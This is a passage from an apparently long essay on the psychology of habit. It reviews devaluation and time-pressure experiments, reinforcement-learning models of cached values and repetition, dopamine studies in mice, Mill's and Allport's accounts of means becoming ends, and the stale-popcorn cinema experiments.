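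A similar doubt applies to *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion* (Sallie, Casero and colleagues, 2025). In an online task, 443 people pressed keys to avoid hearing a scream or a scraping noise. The researchers then turned one of the sounds down to 15% of its volume and counted continued avoidance of it as habit. Participants found the quiet versions less unpleasant, but they may still have wanted to avoid them. People with more symptoms of anxiety and depression avoided the quiet sound more often. They may form stronger habits, as the researchers propose, or they may mind the quiet sound more.

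### Leaving people no time to think

People may override their habits when they have time to think, so an experimenter can try limiting that time. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) did this with a method called forced response. Participants practiced pressing a particular key for each of four images. Some practiced for one session and others for several days. The researchers then changed the correct key for two of the images, and the participants learned the new keys.

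In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The image appeared at an unpredictable moment before that tone, so they sometimes had ample time to prepare and sometimes only a fraction of a second. When time was short, people with long practice pressed the old key more often than people with little practice. When they had more time, the amount of practice made no difference. The old response persisted after the rule changed, but people could override it with a little extra time.

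This comes close to the direct test animal researchers have lacked, because it shows a particular image triggering a particular response. Having four keys helps, since someone guessing would usually press a key other than the old one. But the test doesn't show whether the response persists once people no longer value the outcome. It resembles reaching for a light switch where it used to be, when the person still wants the light on but is mistaken about how to get it. It doesn't cover a commuter who keeps driving down the old street after the reason for going there is gone.

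Other experiments with time limits also show an effect of practice. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) had participants switch between two sets of learned responses. When they responded after about half a second to a second, participants with long training were more biased toward the better-practiced set than those with moderate training. This difference had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds. If long training had just made people tired or careless, the difference should have lasted.

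Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also describe work by David Luque, one of their co-authors, that did change the value of outcomes. People's correct responses were slower when an outcome had lost its value than when it had kept it. This slowing increased with training, but only under time pressure. In a later comparison, however, people who slowed down more did not make more errors with the old key, so slowing and errors may not reflect the same thing.

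### Two tests after the same training

Unlike the snack experiments, the one by Hardwick and colleagues used time pressure and replaced devaluation with remapping, in which the rule about which key to press changes. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, separated these two changes by giving two groups the same training and time pressure but different tests.

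Participants played a character called Sam, who likes meeting people and being out in nature. Four colored buildings stood for organizations that Sam could contact by phone or by bicycle. The right choice for each building earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape. Everyone completed 240 trials a day for six days, or 1,440 in all. In the test, they had to respond on the third of three tones, and the building appeared between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds before that tone.

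In the devaluation experiment, 29 people learned that Sam was now bored with either people or nature, and that they should not respond to the two buildings that led to it. In the remapping experiment, 28 people learned that two of the organizations had changed how they wanted to be contacted. They practiced the new rule without time pressure until they got more than 80% of trials right.

The remapping group behaved like Hardwick and colleagues' participants. With less than half a second to prepare, they responded correctly on 89% of trials with unchanged buildings but only 64% of trials with changed ones. The rate of old responses to the changed buildings fell by 19 percentage points when they had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and by 28 points when they had more than 1.1 seconds.

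In the devaluation group, people responded more often for the devalued outcome when they had longer to prepare, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. If these responses were habits, they should have become rarer. Two participants caused much of the increase by doing the opposite of what they were told. Without them, the increase was clear in only one time window, between 0.8 and 1.1 seconds.

Part of the reason is that people in a hurry often did nothing. With less than half a second, they failed to respond on about a fifth of trials even when the outcome was still valuable. More time made them respond more in general, which could hide a fall in habitual responses. Rafei and colleagues therefore calculated a habit index:

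habit index = 1 − (response rate for the valued outcome − response rate for the devalued outcome)

Someone who always responds for the valued outcome and never for the devalued one scores 0, and someone who responds equally for both scores 1. On this measure, apparent habit decreased only slightly with time, from an average of 0.38 with the least time to about 0.32 with the most. A similar index for the remapping group fell from 0.50 to about 0.10. The devaluation data thus seem to show habit rising with time when researchers count raw responses for the devalued outcome, but falling when they compare those responses with responses for the valued one.

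Even the small fall in the devaluation index may not reflect habit. Rafei and colleagues did not check whether participants valued the devalued picture less after devaluation, and pictures of faces or landscapes may never have mattered much to them. Participants had also begun to forget which building led to which picture, with scores on a knowledge test falling from 93% on the first day to 79% just before the devaluation test. The researchers corrected these mistakes before going on, but people who had scored worse still tended to distinguish less between valued and devalued outcomes. A participant who had learned only which response earned points could be pursuing a goal throughout and still fail a devaluation test that relied on pictures.

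The remapping result is clearer, but Rafei and colleagues had no group with brief training, so they cannot show that six days of practice caused the errors. Participants had learned the new rule only shortly before the test, and anyone might be slow to recall such a new rule. The evidence that old responses grow stronger with practice comes from Hardwick and colleagues, who varied the amount of training.

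### Strong habits, weak control or a lasting want

A person who keeps working for a devalued outcome may have a strong habit, may have an ordinary habit but a weak ability to bring the outcome to mind and act on it, or may still want the outcome. A devaluation test alone gives the same result in all three cases, but the cases should differ in other ways.

A strong habit should become more common with practice. Researchers have found this fairly consistently under time pressure, mostly when participants had to replace one response with another. The evidence is mixed for participants who could take their time. The 2009 experiment found an effect of practice, but the attempts to repeat it did not. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports an effect with a new task.

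If the cause is weak goal-directed control, insensitivity to devaluation should depend on how well people anticipate outcomes. For *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025) scanned 59 people while they waited to see whether a response would bring a picture of a house or a face. Those whose brain activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex more clearly distinguished which picture was coming adjusted more to devaluation, though the researchers call the finding preliminary. De Wit and colleagues cite similar behavioral evidence that people who plan ahead more in a separate decision task are more sensitive to devaluation, whereas the tendency simply to repeat rewarded choices is unrelated to this sensitivity.

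De Wit and colleagues conclude that current devaluation tests mainly measure goal-directed control. This affects how to interpret research on mental illness. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for an outcome after it has been devalued, which some researchers have taken as a sign of forming habits too readily. But in one study, their errors were correlated with poor knowledge of which response produced which outcome, not with how well they had learned which response went with which cue. They may form habits much as other people do but be less able to override them.

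If devaluation was incomplete, people's insensitivity to it should depend on how much they still like the outcome, as it did to some extent in all three datasets that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues analyzed. This possibility is the easiest to check, because an experimenter can ask each participant what they want before the test begins.

These results do not show that everyday habits are rare or weak. Participants in these experiments had only one task and had just heard that something about it had changed, which makes it easy to override a habit. A commuter driving home may be thinking about dinner instead of the route. De Wit and colleagues suggest giving participants a second task or a distraction during the test, so that they have less attention for the first.

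## What a habit stores: past rewards, past choices or a sequence of movements

A devaluation test can show that an action no longer depends on the current value of its outcome, but not what the action depends on instead. Practice must have left something in memory that links the familiar situation to the action, and what it left determines how much an observer can learn from the habit about the person's earlier goals.

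A habit may store how much reward an action has brought, how often the person has performed it, or a sequence of movements that the person performs as a unit. Some psychologists argue instead that a habit serves a current goal that experimenters have overlooked.

### Cached value

A cached value is a stored estimate of how well an action has paid, which an agent can use without thinking about the outcome. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from rewards which actions to take. The simplest rule for learning a cached value is:

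Q(a) becomes Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Q(a) is the cached value of action a, and r is the reward the agent just received for it. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each reward moves Q(a). The difference r − Q(a) is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the reward is larger than expected. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of activity in dopamine neurons signal this error.

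Suppose a rat presses a lever for food that is worth 1 to it, with Q starting at 0 and α set at 0.1. Q rises to 0.1 after the first press, 0.19 after the second and 0.995 after 50. An experimenter then gives the rat an aversion to the food, which is now worth −1. Q stays at 0.995, because the rule changes it only when the rat presses the lever and experiences the result. A planner remembers that pressing produces this food, uses the food's current worth to compute a value of −1 for pressing, and stops at once.

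In an extinction test no food arrives, so r is 0 and Q falls to about 0.35 after ten presses. But Q falls just as fast in a rat that still likes the food, so comparing the two rats shows no effect of devaluation. If the lever delivered the disgusting food, r would be −1 and Q would drop below zero on the seventh press.

Many actions lead to a reward only through other actions. For example, a rat may have to press a lever and then go to a tray to get food. The rule then uses the cached value of the next action in place of the reward still to come. Going to the tray acquires a high value first, and pressing then acquires one because it leads to the tray, but neither value identifies the food.

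An observer who could read a commuter's cached values would learn that the old street used to be rewarding by the commuter's standards at the time, but not whether it was quick, pretty or close to a bakery. Cached values also give more weight to recent rewards. With a learning rate (α) of 0.1, a reward from ten trips ago counts about a third as much as the latest one.

### Choosing between planning and a cached value

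An agent that can both plan and use cached values needs a way to choose between them. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain relies on whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value.

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain than cached values. When a rat finds food in the tray, a planner can immediately re-evaluate every action that leads there, whereas cached values update only one step at a time, working back from the food. Both methods become more certain with practice. But looking ahead takes computation, so a planner has to use shortcuts, such as ignoring some possible paths. These shortcuts add a little error at each step, which more practice does not remove. Cached values avoid this error because they don't require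 looking ahead.

In the simulations, the cached value of pressing the lever eventually became more certain than the planner's estimate, so pressing became a habit. Going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food, stayed under the planner's control. Pressing also stayed under the planner's control when the simulated rat had two actions that earned different foods, because dividing its experience between them left less evidence for each cached value. The model thus reproduces several results from real rats, including the finding that a second action protects against habit.

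Daw and colleagues also offer an alternative to incentive learning to explain why some rats must taste a devalued food again before they press less for it. They suggest that tasting the food reduces the uncertainty in the planner's existing estimates, so the planner takes control of the choice from the cached value. If so, rats with a disabled caching system should not need to taste the food again.

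Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, base the decision on time instead. They assume that planning gives accurate values but is slow. While a rat plans, it misses rewards that it could have earned by acting. The rat should therefore plan only when:

value of perfect information > average reward per second × seconds needed to plan

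The value of perfect information is how much the rat can expect to gain from knowing an action's true value. Suppose the cached estimates are 0.8 for a left lever and 0.5 for a right lever. Learning that the right lever is worth 0.7 would gain the rat nothing, because it would still press the left one. Learning that the right lever is worth 0.9 would gain it 0.1, and so would learning that the left lever is worth only 0.4, because in either case it would switch to the right. The rat averages these gains, weighted by their probability. If it usually earns 0.05 per second and planning takes two seconds, planning about an action is worthwhile only when the average gain for that action is above 0.1.

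With practice the rat's estimates become more precise, so further information is less likely to change its choice and it stops planning. It keeps planning when two actions are equally good, because even a small correction could change its choice. The model also predicts more reliance on habit when rewards come quickly, since the rat then forgoes more reward for each second it spends planning. Evidence from rats conflicts on this point. Hu and colleagues found that habits formed when rewards were frequent, while Garr and colleagues found that they formed when rewards were sparse.

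The rat calculates the value of information only from its cached estimates, which stay the same until it experiences the change in the food. The method can therefore fail just when planning would help most. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with spoken instructions, which can change what a planner knows without affecting the cached values. For example, if a commuter has only read about a new shortcut, stopping to think about the route does not seem worth the time, because years of steady trips have made the cached value of the old street precise.

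### Repetition without value

In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed a model in which habits store no values. As Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) describe it in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, a goal module selects actions for the value of their outcomes, a habit module selects actions the agent has often repeated, whatever their outcomes, and an arbiter weighs the two. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in a separate chapter that treating habits as cached values fits poorly with an older view, found in William James's work, that repetition forms a habit whether or not a reward follows.

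An update of this kind has the same form as the one for cached value, but without a reward:

H(a) becomes H(a) + α(c − H(a))

H(a) is the strength of the habit of doing a in a given situation. The number c is 1 if the agent has just done a in that situation and 0 if it has done something else. Each repetition of an action strengthens the habit of doing it and weakens the habits of doing the alternatives.

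If H also starts at 0 with α at 0.1, 50 presses bring it to 0.995, the same as the cached value. Devaluing the food changes neither number. In the extinction test, ten unrewarded presses reduce Q to 0.35 but raise H to 0.998. A habit of this kind would never fade through lack of reward alone. The goal module would have to make the rat do something else, and that action would then become stronger.

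*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, by Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), provides evidence that the brain has a signal suited to this kind of learning. The difference c − H(a) is an action prediction error, which measures how unexpected an action was in that situation. It is large when an animal first takes an action and small when it repeats its usual one.

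The researchers trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones and then go to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. A correct choice earned a reward. They measured dopamine in the tail (the rear) of the striatum and in the ventral striatum, where dopamine is known to track reward prediction errors.

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. The rise became smaller as the mouse learned the task, and changes in how fast or how sharply the mouse turned did not account for this. The rise was also smaller when the mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger rise, which is consistent with the noise giving the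 mouse no reason to expect that movement. Rewards that were larger or smaller than usual significantly changed dopamine in the ventral striatum but not in the tail.

To test whether the signal causes learning, the researchers used light to release dopamine in the tail on one side of the brain as the mouse left the central port, but only when the tones favored the opposite side. Over a session, the mice increasingly chose that side. Their choices on the stimulated trials themselves showed no bias, so the light did not directly push them there. Light delivered at the time of the reward did not produce this gradual shift. The mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the light, so the dopamine seems to have strengthened the link between sound and movement without being pleasant.

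Mice learned more slowly and never became as accurate if they lacked a working tail of the striatum or had lost only the dopamine neurons leading to it. In other mice, temporarily silencing neurons in this region hardly affected choices early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

Greenstreet and colleagues explain this timing with a computer model. An agent that only repeated its past choices could not learn the task, because it began by choosing left and right at random and kept doing so. An agent that learned from reward could learn the task without repetition, but it learned faster when a repetition system was added. Reward first made its choices consistent, and repetition then strengthened those choices.

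None of these experiments tested whether well-trained mice would keep going to a port after its reward had lost its value, so they do not show that the signal produces habits in the strict sense. The researchers also saw dopamine responses to threats in the same part of the brain and have not yet established how the two kinds of signal are related.

Some evidence suggests that people also learn by repetition. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) used one task that varied how often people chose an option separately from how much it was rewarded, and another that gave no rewards. Choosing an option more often during training led to a stronger habit at test. But this measure of habit had little relation to measures based on value, and none of the laboratory measures was associated with the habits people reported in daily life. Nebe and colleagues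 may have measured a real effect of repetition that contributes little to everyday habits.

If a habit stores only how often someone has repeated an action, an observer who has watched them for years knows everything the habit contains. But a commuter forced onto a street by months of roadworks could form the same habit as one who took it because they liked it.

The habit may still be indirect evidence of an earlier goal. Greenstreet and colleagues point out that animals usually start repeating an action because it brings something they value, so a record of repetition can preserve that value over the long term. But to identify the goal, an observer has to know why the person made the choices that led to the habit, and cannot learn this from the habit itself.

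### Sequences that run as a unit

The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* gives the example of a regular tea drinker, who may combine putting a teabag in the pot, adding hot water and pouring the tea into the single action of making tea. The drinker decides whether to make tea, then carries out the steps without deciding on each one. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that habits in general are sequences of this kind. A goal-directed system chooses between single actions and whole sequences according to what each is likely to achieve. Once a sequence begins, the person carries it out without checking the result of each step.

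A sequence can resist devaluation even if the person has no cached value for any of its steps. Suppose a commuter chooses "drive home the usual way" because it leads home. If one street on the route becomes unpleasant, the commuter does not reconsider at the turn into it, because they already chose the whole trip. But if the commuter no longer wants to go home, perhaps because friends have invited them to dinner, they are unlikely to start the sequence.

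This makes the habits of rats hard to explain, since food seems to be the whole purpose of pressing a lever. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, agree that a rat should start a sequence less often if its final outcome loses value, but argue that devaluation has no effect when the food comes partway through the sequence. An overtrained rat may approach the lever, press it, visit the tray and turn back to the lever as one routine. But an experimenter cannot directly see where a routine begins and ends, and it is not obvious what the rat would gain from it apart from the food.

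Better evidence comes from how rats press. Balleine and Dezfouli describe an experiment by Ostlund and colleagues, who distinguished presses followed by a trip to the tray from presses that were not. Devaluation reduced both kinds, but it had less effect on presses followed by a trip. These press-and-trip sequences also made up a larger share of the pressing for the devalued food than for the other food. In other work, overtrained rats became more sensitive to devaluation as an extinction test went on, which could mean that the routine was breaking up.

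Dezfouli and Balleine tested the idea in 15 people, each of whom made 270 pairs of choices. A participant first pressed one of two keys, which brought up one of two slot machines. Each key led to its usual machine 70% of the time and to the other 30% of the time. The participant then pressed one of the same two keys to play the machine and either won money or did not. The chances of winning changed from time to time, so participants could win more by keeping track of them.

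Suppose a participant presses the left key, gets the machine that the right key usually brings, and wins. A planner would press the right key next, to get back to that machine. An agent relying on cached values would press the left key again, because that press was followed by a win. The participants' first choices mixed these two patterns, and researchers had taken similar results as evidence that people combine planning with cached values. But someone who repeated a winning pair of presses as a unit would also press the left key again.

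The second choice separates these explanations. If the other machine appears, a cached value learned on the previous machine does not favor pressing the same second key. Yet participants tended to press it again when they had won on the previous trial and had repeated their first press. They also made the second press faster when it completed the previous pair (less than 379 milliseconds) than when it did not (more than 437 milliseconds). A model that included action sequences fitted the choices better than one that combined planning with cached values for single actions.

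The sample was small, and Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that their results do not show how people evaluate a whole sequence. People may think about where the sequence leads or rely on a cached value for it. If they rely on a cached value, an observer again learns only about past rewards.

If people think about where a sequence leads, a habit can reveal a current goal, as long as the observer considers the whole sequence, such as the drive home, rather than each turn. But a sequence can start by mistake. *Habits as action sequences* (2015), a set of notes on later work by Dezfouli and Balleine, describes "capture errors", in which a person begins one sequence and slips into a more practiced one that starts the same way. Discover's *Are There Purposeless Behaviors?* gives the example of someone who sets out to go shopping across town and drives to work instead. An observer who saw only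 the trip would wrongly conclude that this person wanted to be at work.

### Whether a habit serves a current goal

In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven* (2020), Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska argue that habitual behavior has a purpose and that habits respond when their rewards become less valuable or less likely. The response may be slow, which they attribute to people paying less attention to the consequences of a routine. One of their examples is a professor who walks to the usual entrance of a building despite knowing that it is closed for renovation. As Wood and colleagues describe their view, the professor still had some goal of using that entrance, and it briefly outweighed the goal of using another.

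Wood and colleagues object that nobody could ever refute the claim that every habit serves some goal. However many goals an experimenter rules out, a critic can always suggest another. Wood and colleagues quote Jan De Houwer, who favors goal-based explanations, as acknowledging this drawback. The objection does not count against the claim that a particular habit serves a particular goal, which an experimenter can test.

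In a 2011 experiment by Neal and colleagues, moviegoers with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it even when it was stale and they said they disliked it. People with weaker habits ate more fresh popcorn than stale. When the researchers served popcorn in a meeting room during music videos, both groups ate more of the fresh popcorn.

De Houwer suggested that people with strong habits may value eating popcorn as part of going to the movies. Wood and colleagues reply that these people should then have reported liking the stale popcorn more, but they did not. That reply is weak, because someone can dislike how popcorn tastes and still enjoy the custom of eating it. Testing people in a meeting room does not settle the matter either, because it removed both the familiar cues and the occasion for the custom.

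A cue with no meaning of its own makes a better test. Wood and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which hungry participants learned to choose carrots whenever an abstract image appeared. When later offered carrots or M&Ms, those with extensive training chose carrots more often if the image was on the screen, while those with little training tended to choose M&Ms either way. An abstract image is unlikely to make anyone want carrots, although some participants may have taken it as a sign of what the experimenter expected.

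In *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, De Houwer, Buabang and colleagues (2023) respond that Wood and colleagues dismissed goal-based explanations too easily. Wood and colleagues had also reanalyzed data from an experiment on action slips by De Houwer's group and concluded that habitual responses arise regardless of a person's goals. De Houwer and colleagues call the reanalysis misleading and report that a more detailed one supports their view.

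Eder, Mitschke and colleagues (2025), in *Motivational control of habits*, tested a different kind of cue-driven action in 41 people lying in a brain scanner. Playing stockbrokers, the participants learned which companies, shown as shapes, went with which of three invented currencies, and then separately learned which button earned each currency. When a shape later appeared, they pressed the button for the matching currency more often, although they had never practiced pressing it in response to that shape. Psychologists call this effect Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. In rats it usually persists after the reward is devalued, so some researchers attribute it to the habit system.

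The researchers then announced that one of the currencies had become worthless, and its shape no longer made participants press more for it. The researchers had predicted that holding back the response would require extra mental control and so increase activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with such control, but activity there fell. Eder and colleagues conclude that participants took the currency's current value into account, with no sign that they were suppressing an unwanted urge.

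Earlier experiments complicate this conclusion. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews one in which making a currency worthless weakened the effect of its cue, but doubling a currency's value did not strengthen the effect. A response that depended only on current value should have changed in both directions. In another experiment, the researchers spoiled the taste of a lemonade that participants had been earning. The cue for it lost its effect if participants had to drink their earnings soon afterward. If they could take the bottles home, the effect disappeared at first but returned later in the test. Eder and Dignath suggest that people let a cue guide them until the result is bad enough to make resisting worth the effort.

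These experiments are evidence against the assumption that any response to a cue must be insensitive to its outcome. They provide less evidence about habits that people have practiced for years, because the participants had never repeated the action in the presence of the cue, whereas a commuter has turned onto the old street at the same lights hundreds of times.

If De Houwer, Kruglanski and Szumowska are right, a habitual action always shows something the person wants now, but it may not be what an observer would guess. The moviegoer eating stale popcorn may want an ordinary evening at the cinema, and the commuter may want to get home without thinking about the route.

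## When an action outlasts its purpose

When someone keeps doing something after the reason for it is gone, they may have come to want it for its own sake, or they may only be doing it out of habit. The philosopher John Stuart Mill described both possibilities in one chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863).

Mill argued that people ultimately desire only happiness. He expected critics to reply that a person of settled virtue does the right thing without thinking of any pleasure in it, and carries on even when the pleasure fades or the pain outweighs it. He accepted this, writing that the will grows out of desire but can separate from it, so that instead of willing a thing because we desire it, "we often desire it only because we will it". He thought the same was true of many indifferent things, which people begin for a reason and continue from habit.

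Mill describes three forms of habitual action. In the first, a person acts unconsciously and notices only afterwards. In the second, they act consciously but against what they would prefer on reflection, as people with harmful indulgences often do. In the third, they carry out a purpose they still hold, as the virtuous person does. All three look like persistence to an observer, but only in the third does the action reliably show what the person wants. Mill concluded that the result of habit "affords no presumption of being intrinsically good".

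Mill needed this distinction because he also held that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. If every persistent action counted as a sign of desire, any habit could help prove its object good. To find out what people really desire, Mill relied on trained self-observation, assisted by observation of others. Self-observation may be less reliable than he assumed, since Neal, Wood and Drolet (2013) suggest that people may mistake a response brought to mind by a familiar setting for their own choice or intention.

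### How a means becomes an end

Earlier in the same chapter, Mill explained how people come to want a thing for itself. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. Yet some people want to possess money more than to use it, and this desire can grow while their desires for the things it buys fade. For them, money has become a part of happiness. Mill thought the same could happen with power, fame and virtue.

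Mill used a "part" of happiness to mean something a person enjoys in its own right. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005) gives the example of a generous person, who takes pleasure in the prospect of giving rather than in the prospect of getting pleasure.

Someone who loves money and someone who acts from habit may both have started by repeatedly doing something as a means to an end, then continued after the original reason was gone. Mill distinguishes them by how they feel now. The lover of money is happy to have it, or expects to be, and is unhappy to go without it. A person who felt neither pleasure in virtue nor pain at lacking it would not desire virtue for itself, though they might still act virtuously from habit.

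This test works poorly for the desires that Mill said we have only because we will their objects. He attributed them to habit, but he also held that desiring a thing for itself is the same as finding the thought of it pleasant. A habit that produces a desire should then also produce some pleasure, and the person would pass the test for wanting the thing for itself. Mill did not say how to tell such a desire from the love of money.

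### The missing premises

Suppose a woman began writing down everything she spent when she was short of money. She is now well off but still does it every evening after dinner, and her son concludes that she must enjoy keeping accounts. He would probably give only the first three of these premises, but his argument needs all six:

1. She began keeping accounts so that she would not run out of money.
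2. She no longer needs to keep them for that purpose.
3. She still keeps them.
4. She knows that she no longer needs to.
5. She expects nothing else from keeping them that she values.
6. People continue an action only if they value it or something they expect from it.

If all six are true, she must value keeping accounts for its own sake. But any of the last three can be false, and each, if false, gives a rival explanation of why she keeps accounts.

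Premise 6 is false if she is acting from habit. In that case, finishing dinner and finding the notebook in its usual drawer prompt her to take it out.

Premise 4 is false if her belief is out of date, perhaps because she has never worked out how far her pension goes. Her valuation could also be out of date if she expects a balanced page to bring the relief it brought when money was short, and hasn't noticed that it no longer does. Rats can make a similar mistake. After a food has made them ill, they can keep working for it until they taste it again.

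Premise 5 is false if the accounts serve a purpose that her son has overlooked. She may use them to catch the bank's mistakes, or as a kind of diary. She may not have put this into words, even to herself. Psychologists who think that all habits serve current goals would keep premise 6 and always look for the error in premise 5.

The son's first premise could also be wrong. If she wanted a diary from the start and just happened to begin it when money was tight, the action has not outlasted its purpose.

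An overlooked purpose can be hard to distinguish from valuing the activity for itself. If keeping accounts calms her, the calm could be a result she is after or part of what she enjoys. One way to find out is to offer a substitute. If she would be just as content to knit for ten minutes, the accounts were a means to calm, but if only the accounts will do, they are closer to what Mill called a part of happiness.

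### Allport's functional autonomy

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) turned the son's conclusion into a general theory of adult motivation. He argued against psychoanalysts, who traced adult interests to the sexual instinct, and against William McDougall, who traced them to a short list of inborn tendencies. Allport agreed that every motive has an origin, but thought that motives stop depending on their origins as a person matures, just as a grown tree no longer depends on its seed. He called this independence functional autonomy, meaning that a person now wants an activity for itself although it began as a means to something else.

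One of Gordon Allport's examples is a sailor who went to sea to earn a living, became a wealthy banker and still craves the sea. Another is a musician who practiced hard after someone insulted their playing and now loves the instrument, though nobody insults them any more. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when careful work costs him money. A mother who first looked after an unwanted child for fear of the neighbors comes to love the child, and stays loyal when the grown child is a disgrace and the neighbors criticize her for it.

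The banker, once a sailor, longs for the sea in an office where nothing triggers his old routine, and the musician longs for the instrument during an enforced absence. The mother keeps helping her child in circumstances quite unlike those in which she began. Habit depends on a familiar situation, so it would not explain these cases well. The workman's behavior is harder to distinguish from habit, because he is still at his bench with his tools.

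Some of Allport's other evidence shows only that a behavior persisted. He cited factory workers who kept up a faster pace after their employer withdrew the bonus for it, and rats that had learned a task while hungry and often still performed it when full. In another experiment, rats trained on a long, difficult path kept using it for a time after learning a short, easy one, like the commuter who ignores the shortcut. Allport took this to show that "old and useless habits have considerable power in their own right", which is different from showing that the rats wanted to take the long path.

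McDougall had already objected that if a means can turn into a motive, the most practiced skills should be the most powerful motives, yet nobody gets dressed because of an overwhelming drive to dress. Allport conceded the point and replied that a skill drives a person only while they are still learning it, as when a child practices walking for its own sake. Once the skill is automatic, the person uses it only for other purposes. Allport argued that art, science and love keep motivating people because nobody ever perfects them.

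The reply fits the musician's case, but it is less clear what the banker has left unfinished at sea. It also weakens the evidence from rats, since a rat that keeps to a well-practiced path is a poor example of an animal still learning a skill.

*The Role of Self-Experience in Personality Theory* (Connelly, 1973) recounts that Allport divided functional autonomy into two kinds in 1961. In the "perseverative" kind, a process started by one motive sustains itself, at least for a while. Allport's examples included routine, addiction and the behavior of rats in experiments. The "propriate" kind covers interests and values that a person identifies with and that shape what they notice, remember and think about. Shippensburg University's *Gordon Allport* describes propriate activity as the sort that makes a person think "that's really me!"

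This division separates the rats from the musician, as an observer needs to do. But Allport did not apply it consistently. According to Connelly, he listed habits among the motives that are not functionally autonomous, yet gave routine as an example of perseverative functional autonomy. Identification is also an imperfect guide to preference, since a man may enjoy a silly television program every night without considering it part of who he is.

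Behaviorists objected that conditioning could explain Allport's examples. In their account, an angler who has usually fished on mild June days may feel like fishing whenever the weather is mild, with no independent love of fishing. Allport answered that this makes a person's interests a matter of chance and does not explain why someone with a strong interest overcomes obstacles to pursue it. Another critic, the philosopher Peter Bertocci, asked in 1940 how someone could remain one continuous person if their motives kept becoming independent of their origins.

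The most serious problem for an observer is that Allport had no reliable test for whether a motive is autonomous. Connelly reports that Allport admitted one cannot always tell whether a motive is wholly adult or still rests on an older drive. Allport proposed that a motive is autonomous to the extent that it seeks new goals. He attributed the change to the purposive nature of human beings, which does little to explain how it happens.

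In his reply to Bertocci, Allport recommended taking a motive at face value unless someone proves that an instinct or a childhood fixation lies behind it. The son reasons similarly. Mill's rule that habit creates no presumption encourages the opposite attitude, although it concerns what is good rather than what moves a person. Persistence alone does not justify Allport's default, because habit is a common cause of persistence and a habitual action looks the same on the surface as one with a current motive.

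### Rats that ran past food

In an experiment by Stoltz and Lott (1964), rats that had learned to run along a runway for food ran past food that the experimenters had placed in their path. The rats still had a reason to want food, but they no longer needed to run the whole way to get some, so the last stretch of the run had outlasted its purpose.

Habit is a more natural explanation for the rats' behavior than a new love of running, particularly if a rat runs the whole length as a single routine without reconsidering partway. But a rat moving at speed may not have noticed the food it passed, or it may have still believed, from what it had learned earlier, that food was only at the far end. The far end may also have had some other attraction, such as being a place where the rat was used to eating undisturbed.

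The rats on the long path are better evidence of habit in one respect, because they had already learned the short path and so did not take the long one out of ignorance. An experimenter could separate the explanations for the runway behavior by changing one thing at a time. A rat with an outdated belief should stop for the food once it has eaten there a few times. A rat that enjoys running should run in an unfamiliar runway with no food in it, and a rat that prefers to eat at the far end might carry the food there.

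### Stale popcorn

The popcorn experiment described earlier was the first of a pair. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 people at a campus cinema a bottle of water and a box of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. They sat apart and watched 15 minutes of movie trailers. Another 60 people got the same popcorn in a nearby meeting room and watched music videos. Afterwards everyone rated the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn at the movies, which served as the measure of habit. The researchers weighed the boxes to measure how much each person ate.

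In the second experiment, all 89 participants were at the cinema. Each held the box by a handle that left only one hand free, so some ate with their usual hand and the rest with the hand they didn't normally use.

The table shows how much freshness changed the amount eaten, in percentage points of the box. A positive number means people ate more of the fresh popcorn.

| Condition | Weak habit | Moderate habit | Strong habit |
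|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema, first experiment | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Meeting room | 11 | 17 | 23 |
| Cinema, usual hand | 12 | 1 | −9 |
| Cinema, other hand | 0 | 6 | 13 |

In the first cinema test, people with strong habits ate about 63% of the box, whether the popcorn was fresh or stale. The 10-point difference between fresh and stale was not statistically significant. Neither was the 9-point difference in the opposite direction when they ate with their usual hand. Freshness did affect how much people with strong habits ate in the meeting room. It probably also had an effect when they used their other hand, though that result fell just short of significance (p = 0.063).

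Outdated valuation is an unlikely explanation. Participants could taste the popcorn as they ate it, and those with strong habits rated the stale popcorn as low as everyone else did. They gave their ratings only after the trailers, so they might not have noticed the taste while eating. But they remembered slightly less about the trailers than other participants did, which does not suggest that the trailers had absorbed their attention.

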